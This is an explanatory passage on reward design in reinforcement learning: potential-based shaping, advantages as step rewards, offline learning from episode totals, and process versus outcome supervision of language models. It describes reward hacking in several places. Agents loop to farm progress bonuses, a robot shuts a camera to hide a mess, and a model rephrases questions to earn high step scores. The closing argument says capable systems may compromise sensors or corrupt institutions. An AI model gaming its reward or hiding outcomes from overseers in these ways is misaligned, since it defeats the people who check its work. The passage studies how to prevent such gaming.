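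*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states, each one step from a state with zero potential. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. The second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With γ = 0.9, the shaped reward is 900 for entering the first and 100 + 9 = 109 for entering the second. The agent wrongly chooses the first for any γ above 10/99.

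Grześ fixes this by setting the potential to zero wherever an episode ends, even if the same state keeps its usual potential in episodes that pass through it. The last step then subtracts the potential the agent had built up, so the total shaping reward is again −Φ(s₀).

The remedy has a side effect when potentials are negative, as they are if Φ is minus the distance to a goal. Ending the episode raises the potential to zero, so the agent gets a positive shaping reward even if it dies. Khabibullaev and Dandekar studied this in a grid crossed by a line of lava with a single gap. Halfway to the goal, stepping into the lava earns a shaping reward of about 0.5, while the best possible step towards the goal earns about 0.12.

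Dying is still never the best policy, because an agent that dies misses the reward for reaching the goal and collects the same total shaping reward as one that gets there. But the agent has to learn this, and early in training, a potential based on straight-line distance caused more than twice as many deaths in the lava.

### Shaping as a starting guess

Potential-based shaping does not change the best policy, so its only possible use is to help the agent find that policy. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that shaping has the same effect on learning as changing the agent's initial Q-values, its estimates of the value of each action in each state. The proof concerns Q-learning, in which the agent keeps a table of these estimates. After each move, the agent shifts Q(s,a) towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the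 best action in the next state. The shift is proportional to the difference between this target and the old estimate.

Take one agent that receives shaping rewards and another that receives none, but whose table starts out higher by Φ(s) for every action in each state s. If Q stands for the first agent's table, the errors are

with shaping: r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)

with the higher start: r + γ max [Q(s′,a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s,a) + Φ(s)]

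These are the same, so both agents make the same corrections, and their tables always differ by Φ(s). That difference is the same for every action in a state, and nearly all the usual ways of choosing an action depend only on how the values in a state compare, so two agents using any of these methods behave identically.

Shaping is therefore a starting guess about how good each state is, which experience gradually overrides. Wiewiora points out that if these starting values are too low, an agent may need time exponential in the size of the problem to find the goal even once. If they are optimistic and the environment is deterministic, it needs only polynomial time.

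This guarantee matters more now that researchers take potentials from language models. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on the fact that the best policy stays the same even if the model misjudges a state. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) makes the same point about potentials from text models, but warns that a bad Φ can slow learning without limit.

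Designers who let a language model write the reward lack even this protection. The rewards in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) do not have the potential form, and the paper identifies bonuses that repeat at every step as the greater danger, because an agent can collect more of them by delaying the end of the task. A bonus given only once for a milestone avoids that problem but can still change which runs the agent prefers.

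Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured how much the choice of potential matters, in 160 training runs with 10 per condition. They compared a potential based on the straight-line distance to the goal with one based on the length of the shortest path around the obstacles. In the lava grid, the path-length potential sped up learning, whether the agent saw a 7 × 7 or a 5 × 5 area. The straight-line potential made no clear difference to learning speed compared with no shaping. Ten runs per condition is a small sample, and one comparison only just reached statistical significance, so we should trust the direction of the result more than its size.

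They also included a version of the bicycle reward, which rewarded progress but didn't penalize retreat. In their grid, moving back and forth between two neighbouring squares forever is worth about 2 under this reward, while reaching the goal is worth at most 1. None of the 20 agents trained on it learned the task.

Even with the better potential, some agents with the 5 × 5 view got stuck in loops and never learned when the grid had a wall instead of lava. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the cause was the small reward an agent gets for standing still at a negative potential, like the 0.1 for leaving a mess in the room. They added a constant to the potential to turn this reward into a penalty, but the loops remained, so the reward cannot be the whole explanation.

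Jeon and colleagues trained a running robot with extra reward terms for an upright posture, the right height and symmetrical legs. They found that using these terms as potentials made learning only marginally faster than adding them to the reward directly. The main benefit was that the potential version was much less sensitive to the weight on each term, which saves the designer a lot of tuning.

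### Potentials over actions

A designer often knows that an action is good without being able to say how good each state is. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, describe an extension for this case, which Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan proposed in 2003. The potential now depends on the action as well:

F = γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a)

where a′ is the action the agent takes next. The rewards still telescope, but the total is now −Φ(s₀,a₀), which depends on the agent's first action. Shaping therefore lowers the value of each action by a different amount:

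Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s,a)

The agent has to add Φ(s,a) back before it compares its options. Suppose that in the room, with the true reward, the designer advises cleaning by setting Φ = 2 for cleaning up a mess and 0 for everything else. The action value of cleaning falls from −0.2 to −2.2, while the value of waiting one step and then cleaning stays at −1.18. An agent that chose the higher value would put off cleaning, against the designer's advice. Adding the 2 back makes cleaning the better choice again.

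The advice backfires because the agent receives the reward for an advised action one step before taking it, then loses that reward when it takes the action. The agent has no lasting gain from following the advice, so the advice cannot change which policy is best.

In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues tried to go further and accept any reward for actions as advice, without asking the designer for a potential. Their method learns Φ during training, as an action value for the *negative* of the advice R†. Once Φ has settled, it satisfies

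Φ(s,a) = −R†(s,a) + γ E[Φ(s′,a′)]

so the average shaping reward, γ E[Φ(s′,a′)] − Φ(s,a), is exactly R†(s,a). They tested it on a 20 × 20 grid with the goal in the bottom right corner, and advised the agent to move right or down. An agent that received this advice as ordinary reward found a profitable loop and lost interest in the goal. With the new method, the same advice made the agent learn faster than it did with no advice. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that if Φ starts at zero, the agent has nothing to add back and the best policy is safe.

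*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), by Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues including Harutyunyan, identified the mistake. At time t the agent has to add back the current potential Φₜ, and the starting potential is the right correction only for the first action. Once Φ has settled, it equals minus the long-run value of the advice. Subtracting it from Q therefore adds that value to Q, just as if the advice had been given as ordinary reward. The necessity half of the theorem already made the original claim doubtful, since a reward that can match any advice on average cannot leave the best policy unchanged in every environment unless the agent corrects for it.

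Behboudian and colleagues confirmed the flaw on a 2 × 2 grid with advice that led away from the goal. The original method never settled on the best policy, even with more exploration. Adding back Φₜ fixed this, but with good advice the corrected method learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. Good advice makes Φ more negative over time, so the agent adds back a value more negative than the potentials used in its earlier rewards, which discourages the actions that the advice favours.

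In their alternative, the agent learns Q from the original reward and learns a separate value for the advice. When choosing an action, it adds the two, with a weight on the advice that falls from 1 to 0 during training. The advice therefore affects what the agent tries early on but not its final policy. This sped up learning on the 20 × 20 grid and on a task of balancing a pole on a cart. How fast the weight falls still needs tuning, and on the small grid Behboudian and colleagues set it according to whether the advice was good or bad, which a designer may not know in advance.

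### The optimal value function as the potential

Ng and colleagues recommended choosing a potential close to V*, the value function of the best policy. If Φ equals V* exactly, the expected shaped reward for taking action a in state s is

E[r + γV*(s′)] − V*(s) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s)

The expected shaped reward, Q*(s,a) − V*(s), is the action's advantage under the best policy. It is 0 for the best action, since Q*(s,a) = V*(s), and negative for every worse action. The agent can therefore behave optimally by taking the action with the highest expected immediate shaped reward. It can use a discount factor of 0 for its own learning, as long as the shaping formula keeps the original γ.

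In the room, V* is −0.2 with a mess and 0 without one. When there is a mess, the immediate shaped reward is 0 for cleaning, −0.98 for waiting and −1.03 for shutting the camera. On a clean floor, it is 0 for waiting and −1.18 for spilling. The robot no longer needs to look ahead, because V* already accounts for the later consequences of each action.

A designer who knew V* would already have solved the problem, so in practice Φ is an estimate. Klassen describes how Ng and colleagues made one for a grid in which each step gives a reward of −1 and a move succeeds with probability 0.8. They estimated the number of steps to the goal by dividing the distance by 0.8, and used the negative of that number as Φ. A designer can also use the agent's own value estimates as they improve. Khabibullaev and Dandekar cite a 2025 experiment by Adamczyk and colleagues in which this helped learning in some environments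 and made it worse in others.

A myopic agent needs a much better estimate of V* than a far-sighted one. Suppose cleaning gave a reward of −5 instead of −0.2. It would still be worth doing, because leaving the mess would give a total discounted reward of −10. With a potential of −1 for a mess, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 still learns to clean, since the theorem holds for any Φ. A myopic agent compares −5 + 1 = −4 for cleaning with −1 + 0.1 = −0.9 for waiting, so it waits forever. It would clean only if the potential for a mess were below about −4.4, close to the mess's V* of −5.

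Experiments with estimated value functions fit this pattern. Jeon and colleagues describe earlier work that trained a pole-balancing system with a discount factor of zero, using a value function from a simulation as the potential. When that value function was too inaccurate, the researchers had to raise the discount factor above zero.

The potential must also come from the right objective, and an overseer whose approval replaces V* must judge by that objective too. Suppose the designer computes V* from the penalty for messes in view. The best policy under that penalty is to shut the camera, so V* is −0.05 for a mess in view and 0 once the camera is shut. The immediate shaped reward is then −0.15 for cleaning and 0 for shutting the camera, so a myopic robot shuts the camera on the first step.

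## When scoring each step is equivalent to scoring the outcome

Shaping adds rewards for progress to an outcome reward. Designers also use *process supervision*, which gives the agent feedback on each step and not only on the final result. This usually takes more work, because someone has to judge every step, but it seems to provide much more information. A single score at the end of 20 steps doesn't show which steps earned it.

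In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025), Jia, Rakhlin and Xie study *offline* learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed dataset and cannot try things for itself. They prove that a learner given only each episode's total reward may need more episodes than one given the true reward at every step, but the increase is at most a factor of a fixed power of the episode length, provided that the data cover the relevant situations.

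### Recovering step rewards from totals

The method is ordinary least squares. Write H for the number of steps in an episode and R for its recorded total. From a set of candidate reward functions, the learner picks the r̂ that minimizes

Σ [r̂(s₁,a₁) + … + r̂(s_H,a_H) − R]²

where the outer sum is over the episodes in half of the data. It then uses r̂ to fill in the missing step rewards in the other half, and passes the result to any offline algorithm that expects step rewards.

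The fitted rewards match the totals on episodes like those in the data, but a new policy may produce different episodes. *Coverage* measures how different they can be. Let d(s,a) be the probability of reaching state s and taking action a there at a given step. The coverage coefficient of a policy π is

C(π) = max d_π(s,a) / d_data(s,a)

where the maximum is over all steps, states and actions. If C(π) = 2, the policy does nothing more than twice as often as the data do.

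The ratio of probabilities for whole episodes can be exponentially larger than C. Suppose each step has one state and two actions, and a fair coin flip chose each action in the data. A policy that always takes the first action has C = 2, but its 20-step episode has probability 1/2²⁰ in the data, so the ratio for whole episodes is over a million.

Jia and colleagues show that the smaller coefficient is enough. In their Theorem 1, totals lie between 0 and 1, the true reward function is among the candidates, and the dataset has n episodes. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy π satisfies

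|J_r̂(π) − J(π)| ≲ H^(3/2) × √[C(π) × log(N/δ) / n]

Here J(π) is the policy's true expected total, J_r̂(π) is its expected total under the fitted rewards, N is the number of candidates, and ≲ leaves out a constant factor. To halve the guaranteed error, the learner needs four times as many episodes. If the episodes become twice as long and coverage stays the same, it needs eight times as many.

C(π) is enough even though errors in the fitted rewards can cancel. If r̂ is too high at one step and too low at a later one, the total can still be right, and a new policy might encounter only the first error. But in the data, episodes that reach the same state continue in the same variety of ways, however they got there. An error made before a commonly visited state can cancel in all these continuations only if it is nearly the same on every route to that state, in which case it also cancels for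 a new policy.

This argument works only if different episodes pass through the same states. A language model's state is usually all the text so far, so by the end of an episode the state is unique to that episode. As Jia and colleagues acknowledge, C(π) is then essentially as large as the ratio for whole episodes. An agent with poor sensors has the same problem if it treats its full history as its state.

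Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, work out how much more data is needed when only each episode's total reward is recorded. If an episode has H steps, each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, and coverage is good, getting within ε of the best policy takes about H⁴/ε² episodes, up to logarithmic factors. The known minimum with step rewards is about H³/ε². The extra factor of H remains even when each step has only one possible state and there are no dynamics to learn, so it comes entirely from seeing the sum of the H rewards instead of each one.

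Learning from outcomes alone can take many more episodes if the outcome is not a sum of step rewards. Ren and Xie consider tasks in which an episode succeeds only if every step does. If each step has two actions and the data come from choosing between them by coin flip, nearly every episode fails and gives the learner almost no information. For 20 steps, by their bound, the learner needs at least 262,144 episodes to bring the expected shortfall below 1/8. With step rewards, it would learn the right action at each step after a handful of episodes.

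We could turn this outcome into a sum by recording in the state whether any step has failed and giving a reward of 1 at the end if none has. But almost no run in the coin-flip data would reach the last step without a failure, so C would rise from 2 to 2²⁰. The theorem of Jia and colleagues still holds, but it no longer guarantees efficient learning.

Learning by trial and error is harder because the agent also has to find informative episodes. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies a fundamental separation between outcome feedback and step feedback in that setting, so the offline result does not always carry over.

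### The totals have to be true

Both offline results assume that somebody recorded the true totals, though Ren and Xie allow noise as long as the recorded total is right on average for each episode. The error from a hidden mess doesn't average out, because it makes the total wrong in the same direction every time.

If the agent is penalized for messes in view, then in the room with one mess and one camera, shutting the camera has a higher return than cleaning. Rewards fitted to a dataset of those returns will reproduce the error, and more episodes will only increase the learner's confidence that shutting the camera is better.

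Comparing episodes has the same problem. Both papers extend their results to data in which someone only picks the better of two episodes, but they assume these choices depend on the true totals. In Lang and colleagues' software-installation example, the person's choices depend on what the log shows. The equivalence between step rewards and totals therefore doesn't help an overseer who cannot see the result.

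### Advantages as step rewards

A designer who can measure outcomes can also turn them into step scores directly. Choose any reference policy μ and let the reward for each action be its advantage under μ:

A_μ(s,a) = E[r + γV_μ(s′)] − V_μ(s)

The values telescope along a run, as potentials do in the shaping theorem. For any policy π, the expected discounted sum of these advantages is

E[A_μ(s₀,a₀) + γA_μ(s₁,a₁) + …] = J(π) − J(μ)

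This is the *performance difference lemma*, which Kakade and Langford published in 2002. Since J(μ) doesn't depend on π, the sums rank all policies in the same order as their true returns, even if the reference policy μ is a bad one.

In the room example, let μ be the policy that only waits. Cleaning up the mess then has an advantage of 9.8, as before. Spilling on a clean floor has an advantage of −10, because the waiting policy would never clean up the new mess.

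| What the robot does | Advantage at each step | Discounted sum | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleans once, then waits | 9.8, 0, 0, … | 9.8 | −0.2 |
| Shuts the camera, then waits | −0.05, 0, 0, … | −0.05 | −10.05 |
| Cleans and spills in turn | 9.8, −10, 9.8, … | 4.21 | −5.79 |
| Waits with the camera open | 0, 0, 0, … | 0 | −10 |

Every sum is the true return plus 10. The loop still earns 4.21, the same as when the designer rewarded each mess removed, but cleaning once now earns more because its advantage includes every later penalty it prevents.

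In practice, a designer has to estimate the advantages, for example by letting μ finish the task many times from the same point and averaging the outcomes. Jia and colleagues bound the harm from errors in these estimates, for episodes of H steps without discounting. If the root-mean-square error is ε, and the trained policy comes within ε′ of the best total under the estimated rewards, its true return falls short of the best by at most

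2H√C × ε + ε′

where C now measures how well the situations used to check the estimates cover everything that any policy might do.

Action values do not work the same way, although some designers use them as step rewards. Jia and colleagues give a two-step counterexample. The agent first goes left or right, which earns nothing. On the left it can then choose a reward of 1 or 0, and on the right 2/3 or 1/2. The reference policy goes left and takes the 0, and on the right it would take the 1/2. Its action values at the first step are therefore 0 for left and 1/2 for right.

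| Path | True return | Sum of action values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Left, then 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right, then 2/3 | 2/3 | 7/6 | 2/3 |
| Right, then 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |

An agent that maximizes the sum of action values goes right and gets 2/3 instead of 1. The action value of going right already includes the 1/2 that the reference policy would collect there, and the agent then gets credit for the second step again. Advantages avoid this double counting because the second step's advantage is only what the agent gains over the reference policy's 1/2.

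### Adding advantages up or maximizing each one

The guarantee for advantages depends on training the agent to maximize their sum. Suppose it instead takes the action with the highest advantage at each step. In the same two-step example, going right has an advantage of 1/2 and going left has an advantage of 0, so the agent goes right and earns 2/3.

This is better than the reference policy, which earns 0. Taking the action with the highest advantage in every state never does worse than the reference policy, since each of those advantages is at least zero. But it gives only one round of improvement. The advantage of going left is calculated as if the reference policy will make the next choice and waste it, even though the improved agent would choose well. If the designer recomputes the advantages for the improved agent, going left is worth 1 and going right is worth 2/3, so the agent takes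 the best path after the second round.

In the room, one round is enough to reach the best policy, because the action with the highest advantage is cleaning when there is a mess and waiting when there isn't. Tasks that need several coordinated changes to the reference policy may take more rounds. The same limitation applies to training on an overseer's approval of single actions when the overseer assumes a fixed policy will take over afterwards.

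### Automated step scores for mathematics

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, used advantages to train language models to solve mathematics problems. The state is the problem plus the steps written so far, and the action is the next step. To estimate the chance of success after a step, they sampled many completions from that point and used a program to check how many reached the right answer. They then trained a *process reward model*, which scores intermediate steps, to predict how much each step changes this chance.

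Earlier automated methods scored each step by the chance of success after taking it, which is an action value. This can mislead a search that keeps only the most promising partial solutions. A step that lowers the chance of success by 0.05 from a good position can outrank a step that raises it by 0.20 from a poor one.

Scoring steps by their advantages requires choosing a reference policy, called the *prover*. If the prover is the model being trained, its advantages add nothing, because the usual training method already computes them from the outcomes. A very weak prover fails after almost any step and a very strong one succeeds, so both give advantages close to zero.

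A prover that makes K attempts and succeeds if any of them is correct best separates good steps from bad ones when K is moderate. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success after a bad step and a 30% chance after a good one. With four attempts, the chances are 34% and 76%, so the gap grows from 20 points to 42. With 32 attempts, they are 97% and nearly 100%, and the gap shrinks to about 3 points.

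In the update that Setlur and colleagues derive, the weight on each step is

Q_π(s,a) + α × A_μ(s,a)

where π is the model in training, μ is the prover and α sets the balance. The action value Q_π credits a step with the final outcome, but A_μ credits it only with its own progress. If the update also credited each step with all later prover advantages, they would telescope to the outcome minus a number that depends only on the current state. On average, the model would then learn nothing that the outcome reward didn't already teach it. The prover helps because the update does not add its advantages up, but this also means that the guarantee for summed advantages does not protect the best policy. Setlur and colleagues accordingly require a prover that doesn't disagree too strongly with the model about which steps are good.

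The experiments used Google's Gemma models. Searching with the new scores was over 8% more accurate than ranking complete solutions with a model trained on outcomes. Reinforcement learning with the new scores made the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter models more than 7% more accurate than training on outcomes alone did, and it reached the same accuracy with about a sixth of the data. The smallest model was the best prover for both. Using a strong prover's action values as rewards failed badly because the models learned only to rephrase the question. A strong prover can solve the problem even after a rephrasing, so those steps kept earning high scores.

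### A condition on the best actions

Many step rewards are not exact advantages, so a designer needs a way to check whether they still lead to the right behaviour. In *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* (2026), Wu, Wang and Yao give a condition for this. Let h be the agent's history so far. Let Q_step(h,a) be the highest expected sum of step rewards the agent can get after taking action a, and let Q_out(h,a) be the same for the outcome reward. Their Proposition 5.1 states that every policy that is best for the step rewards is also best for the outcome if and only if, at every history,

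the actions with the highest Q_step are all among the actions with the highest Q_out

If a bad action ties for the highest Q_step, an agent can take it without losing any step reward. Individual step scores can be wrong, as long as the actions with the highest sums are the right ones.

The proposition follows almost directly from the definitions. It is useful in practice when a task is small enough for a researcher to compute both sets of actions and count the histories where the condition fails. Wu and colleagues also give a sufficient condition: the best action always beats the others by at least some margin under the outcome reward, and every Q_step is within half that margin of Q_out.

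### Choosing tools to find a hidden target

Wu and colleagues tested the condition on a task where an agent must identify a hidden target among four candidates. The agent has six tools that each give one of three readings, and the prompt lists how likely each reading is for each candidate. One tool gives a noisy indication of which pair the target belongs to, two are specialists that distinguish the candidates within one pair, two are weaker shortcuts, and one is useless. Each call uses 1 or 2 units of a limited budget. A correct answer earns δ^C, where C is the number of units used so far and δ is between 0.96 and 0.995, and a wrong answer earns nothing.

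The task is small enough for a Bayesian planner to compute the best action at every history, using a belief about the target, as in the work of Kaelbling and colleagues. Wu and colleagues compared the trained agents with this planner and with the *knowledge gradient*, a short-sighted rule based on how much one more call would raise the chance of answering correctly immediately afterwards, ignoring later calls. In a sample of 256 tasks, the planner earned 0.770 on average and the short-sighted rule earned 0.716.

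They trained the same small transformer on four signals:

- **Outcome reward:** the agent receives δ^C for a correct final answer and nothing before that.
- **One-step process reward:** a hand-written verifier scores how much each call improves its confidence in an answer, after allowing for the cost. Training credits each action only with its own score.
- **Outcome-preserving process reward:** the agent receives the outcome reward plus potential-based shaping, with a deliberate distortion of up to 0.05 in the potential.
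- **Imitation of the planner:** the agent learns to match a softened version of the planner's choices and receives no reward.

The test used 1,024 histories in which the planner and the short-sighted rule choose different actions. The table gives averages over five training runs.

| Training signal | Agrees with the planner | Agrees with the short-sighted rule | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 88.7% | 8.1% | 3.2% |
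| One-step process reward | 11.4% | 86.5% | 2.1% |
| Outcome-preserving process reward | 87.9% | 8.8% | 3.3% |
| Imitation of the planner | 93.4% | 4.3% | 2.3% |

The one-step reward made the agent short-sighted without making it noticeably worse at interpreting the evidence. Wu and colleagues could read the correct belief about the target from the network's internal activity almost as accurately as in the agent trained on outcomes. But the two agents used that belief differently. When the number of remaining calls rose from two to four, with the evidence and available actions unchanged, the outcome-trained agent shifted 18.7% of its probability to different actions, compared with 2.1% for the agent trained on the one-step reward.

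Changing the verifier did not solve the problem. Wu and colleagues tried 12 versions with different weights on confidence and on each piece of evidence. With credit only for the immediate step, every version violated the ordering condition on 38% to 52% of a wider set of 4,096 histories.

### Giving credit for later progress

They then kept the verifier fixed and varied γ, the discount on credit for later step rewards. This verifier weighs the evidence correctly and scores only the probability of the best answer. At γ = 0, the best actions under its scores are exactly those of the short-sighted rule. At γ = 1, the step rewards telescope to the discounted probability that the final answer is correct, minus the confidence at the start, so the best actions are those of the planner.

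| γ | Agrees with the planner | Agrees with the short-sighted rule | Violations in 1,024 histories | Violations in 4,096 histories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.9% | 90.5% | 1,024 | 1,540 |
| 0.50 | 21.0% | 72.1% | 836 | 1,076 |
| 0.70 | 49.0% | 42.4% | 482 | 628 |
| 0.90 | 84.3% | 11.4% | 58 | 110 |
| 0.95 | 87.8% | 8.8% | 0 | 24 |
| 0.99 | 88.6% | 8.2% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 87.9% | 8.8% | 0 | 0 |

The agents' behaviour crossed over between γ = 0.50 and γ = 0.70. On the 1,024 histories, which exclude close decisions, the violations disappeared between γ = 0.90 and γ = 0.95. On the wider set, they lasted until between γ = 0.98 and γ = 0.99, but the last margins are so small that numerical error could change this result.

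These thresholds also depend on task length. The agents trained on episodes with at most four calls, and a discount of 0.95 reduces a reward three steps away by only 14%. The same discount reduces a reward 100 steps away by more than 99%.

The verifier computes its scores from the same prior and probabilities that the agent has, without observing the target or the outcome. At γ = 1 it therefore recovers the right ranking, as the belief-based reward does. This is also why it needs a correct model. Wu and colleagues note that if the verifier weighs the evidence incorrectly, maximizing the sum of its scores maximizes its own final confidence measure, which may favour different actions than rewarding the true outcome would.

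They repeated the comparison with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small pretrained language model that read the task in ordinary English. After outcome training, its choices were again closer to the planner's than to the short-sighted rule's. After training on the one-step reward, they were closer to the short-sighted rule's. Both patterns held when the descriptions were reworded.

Wu and colleagues caution that their theory doesn't guarantee training will find the best policy, and that matching a rule's choices doesn't show the network uses that rule internally. Their tasks are small, their verifiers are written by hand, and their shaping reward preserves the best actions exactly, despite its distortion. The experiments therefore don't show how well agents would cope with a learned verifier that makes arbitrary errors. Even the language model was given the exact probabilities for every tool and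 a fixed list of actions, which an agent working with unfamiliar tools would not have.

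## Process supervision of language models: what the experiments found

Wu and colleagues scored each tool call with a formula, but no such formula exists for a line of written reasoning. To reward a language model's reasoning steps, researchers usually ask people to judge a sample of them, then train a process reward model to predict those judgments. The main alternative is an *outcome reward model*, which learns only from whether each solution reached the right answer.

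### How a process reward model works

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained models with both kinds of feedback at DeepMind. They used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. Each line the language model writes counts as a step.

Annotators compared each solution with a reference solution and marked the first step with a major mistake. A step has a major mistake if it is wrong, or if the solver would have to undo it to reach the right answer. Steps before the first major mistake get the label "correct", and that step and all later ones get "incorrect". The process reward model is a language model trained to predict this label after each step.

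The outcome reward model works the same way, except that every step in a solution gets the same label, based on the final answer. Its score after a step therefore estimates the chance that the solution will reach the right answer, while the process reward model's score estimates the chance that the solution contains no mistake so far.

Both models can choose among sampled solutions. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) multiplies the step scores of a process reward model to get the probability that every step is correct. Ten steps at 0.98 give 0.82, but if one of them scores 0.2, the product falls to 0.17. Twenty steps at 0.98 give only 0.67, so this rule slightly favours short solutions. Uesato and colleagues instead use a weighted vote. They add up the scores of solutions that share a final answer, choose the answer with the highest total, and show the best-scoring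 solution that reaches it.

Either model can also supply the reward in training. Uesato and colleagues used *expert iteration*, which alternates between searching for good solutions and training the language model to imitate them. With the process reward model, they sampled 96 candidates for the next step, kept the highest-scoring one, and repeated until the solution was complete. With the outcome reward model, they sampled 96 whole solutions and kept the best. A third version used no reward model and kept solutions that reached the right answer.

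The process version treats each step as a separate episode, so a step gets no credit for what it makes possible later. This is the same as a discount factor of 0, which made Wu and colleagues' agents short-sighted.

### Grade-school mathematics: similar answers, different reasoning

Uesato and colleagues measured two kinds of error. Final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong answer. Reasoning error, which they call trace error, is the share of correctly answered problems whose solution contains at least one wrong step, so a designer who checks only the answers can't detect it.

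| How the model learned | How it chose among 96 solutions | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reward for right answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Reward from the outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitation | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
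| Imitation | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then reward from the outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then reward from the process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

When the final answer was chosen by majority vote, rewarding right answers was almost as accurate as training the model to imitate full written solutions. People had to supply only one to four tokens (short pieces of text) per question instead of hundreds. But the model's reasoning was worse. In one problem, it had to work out how many face masks a man uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. It correctly answered 12, but its solution included the statement that there are "2 days in a day".

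The reasoning error rates are noisy. Two people judged each solution. The rate is 7.9% counting only errors that both of them marked and 31.7% counting errors that either of them marked, and the 19.8% is the average of the two. The differences of about one percentage point in the lower rows could easily be chance.

The outcome reward model also reduced reasoning errors, although it was trained without labels showing which steps were wrong. Its predictions matched people's step labels 85% of the time, but matched labels based on the final answer, the kind it was trained on, only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for the model than working out the answer internally. They warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to the right answer.

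Training on one step at a time did no visible harm, with a final-answer error of 12.9% compared with 12.7%. The solutions labelled by people averaged about six steps, and the question contained all the information, so the model had little need to plan ahead.

### Competition mathematics: better answers too

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used a much stronger model, GPT-4, and a harder problem set, MATH. They collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems and released them as a dataset called PRM800K. People labelled steps as positive, negative or neutral, and in most of the data they stopped at the first negative step.

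The labellers mostly saw solutions that the current process reward model rated highly but that had wrong final answers. The model must have scored at least one step wrongly in each, so the labels corrected its errors. In a smaller experiment, choosing solutions this way made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient as choosing them at random.

Lightman and colleagues then sampled 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. The process reward model's top choice had the right answer for 78.2% of the problems. The outcome reward model did only slightly better than a majority vote, and the process reward model's lead over both grew as the number of samples increased. The ranking was the same on 234 questions from recent school exams and competitions, with 100 samples each:

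| Test | Process reward model | Outcome reward model | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All questions | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so this comparison is unfair. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained smaller reward models on identical solutions, using the large process reward model in place of human labellers. Step labels worked better than outcome labels at every dataset size. Outcome labels from the large model worked better than those from checking the final answer, because that check also passes solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning.

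All of these experiments tested how well a reward model selects from a fixed set of solutions. Lightman and colleagues deliberately left out reinforcement learning, so their results don't show what happens when a language model is trained to maximize the step scores.

### Why the two studies differ

Uesato and colleagues found little difference in final-answer error between the two kinds of reward model (14.1% against 14.8%), while Lightman and colleagues found a large difference in performance. Lightman and colleagues attribute the discrepancy mainly to the amount of step supervision. Uesato and colleagues had 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions, about one eightieth as many labels as PRM800K. They trained their outcome reward model on roughly 680,000 solutions, 96 for each of about 7,100 problems. In Lightman and colleagues' smaller experiments, a little process supervision also did about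 as well as a lot of outcome supervision, and process supervision did better when the amounts were equal.

Each group describes its favoured method as the more efficient one because outcome supervision needs less human labelling per question, while process supervision needs fewer solutions.

Problem difficulty probably matters as well. When most sampled solutions are wrong, labeling another one wrong adds little information, but a step label also shows where the solution went wrong. On grade-school problems, the outcome reward model had already learned to check steps, so step labels could add less.

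### When to supervise the process

Uesato and colleagues propose the general rule that outcome feedback suits tasks with a reliable and complete measure of the result, and process feedback suits the rest. Outcome feedback works well for chip design because a designer can measure power consumption and area, whereas judging each design decision would take detailed expertise. For factual questions, the process matters even when the answer is right, because the person asking often can't rely on the answer without seeing its sources.

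The rule is to use process feedback where the result is hidden, but this is possible only if people who understand the steps are available to give it. Mathematics is also an unusually easy test, because the steps that people would reject are usually the ones that lead to wrong answers. Uesato and colleagues contrast this with manipulating a user, which people would reject even though it could raise the user's reported satisfaction.

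They and Lightman and colleagues both draw on a safety argument that Stuhlmüller and Byun made in 2022 at Ought, an organisation that was building an AI research assistant. It has five premises:

1. For many important tasks, such as forecasting decades ahead or setting policy, collecting data on outcomes is very expensive or impossible.
2. Designers who train on outcomes will therefore use substitute measures, which don't fully distinguish good results from results that only look good.
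3. As systems become more capable, they will eventually find the easiest ways to raise these measures, even if that means compromising sensors or corrupting institutions.
4. People can judge some work without waiting for its result. Engineers had reason to expect the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it.
5. People, perhaps with help from AI, can divide long tasks into short ones that they can judge in this way.

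The conclusion is that designers should train systems on the short tasks, which removes the outcome measure that a system could exploit.

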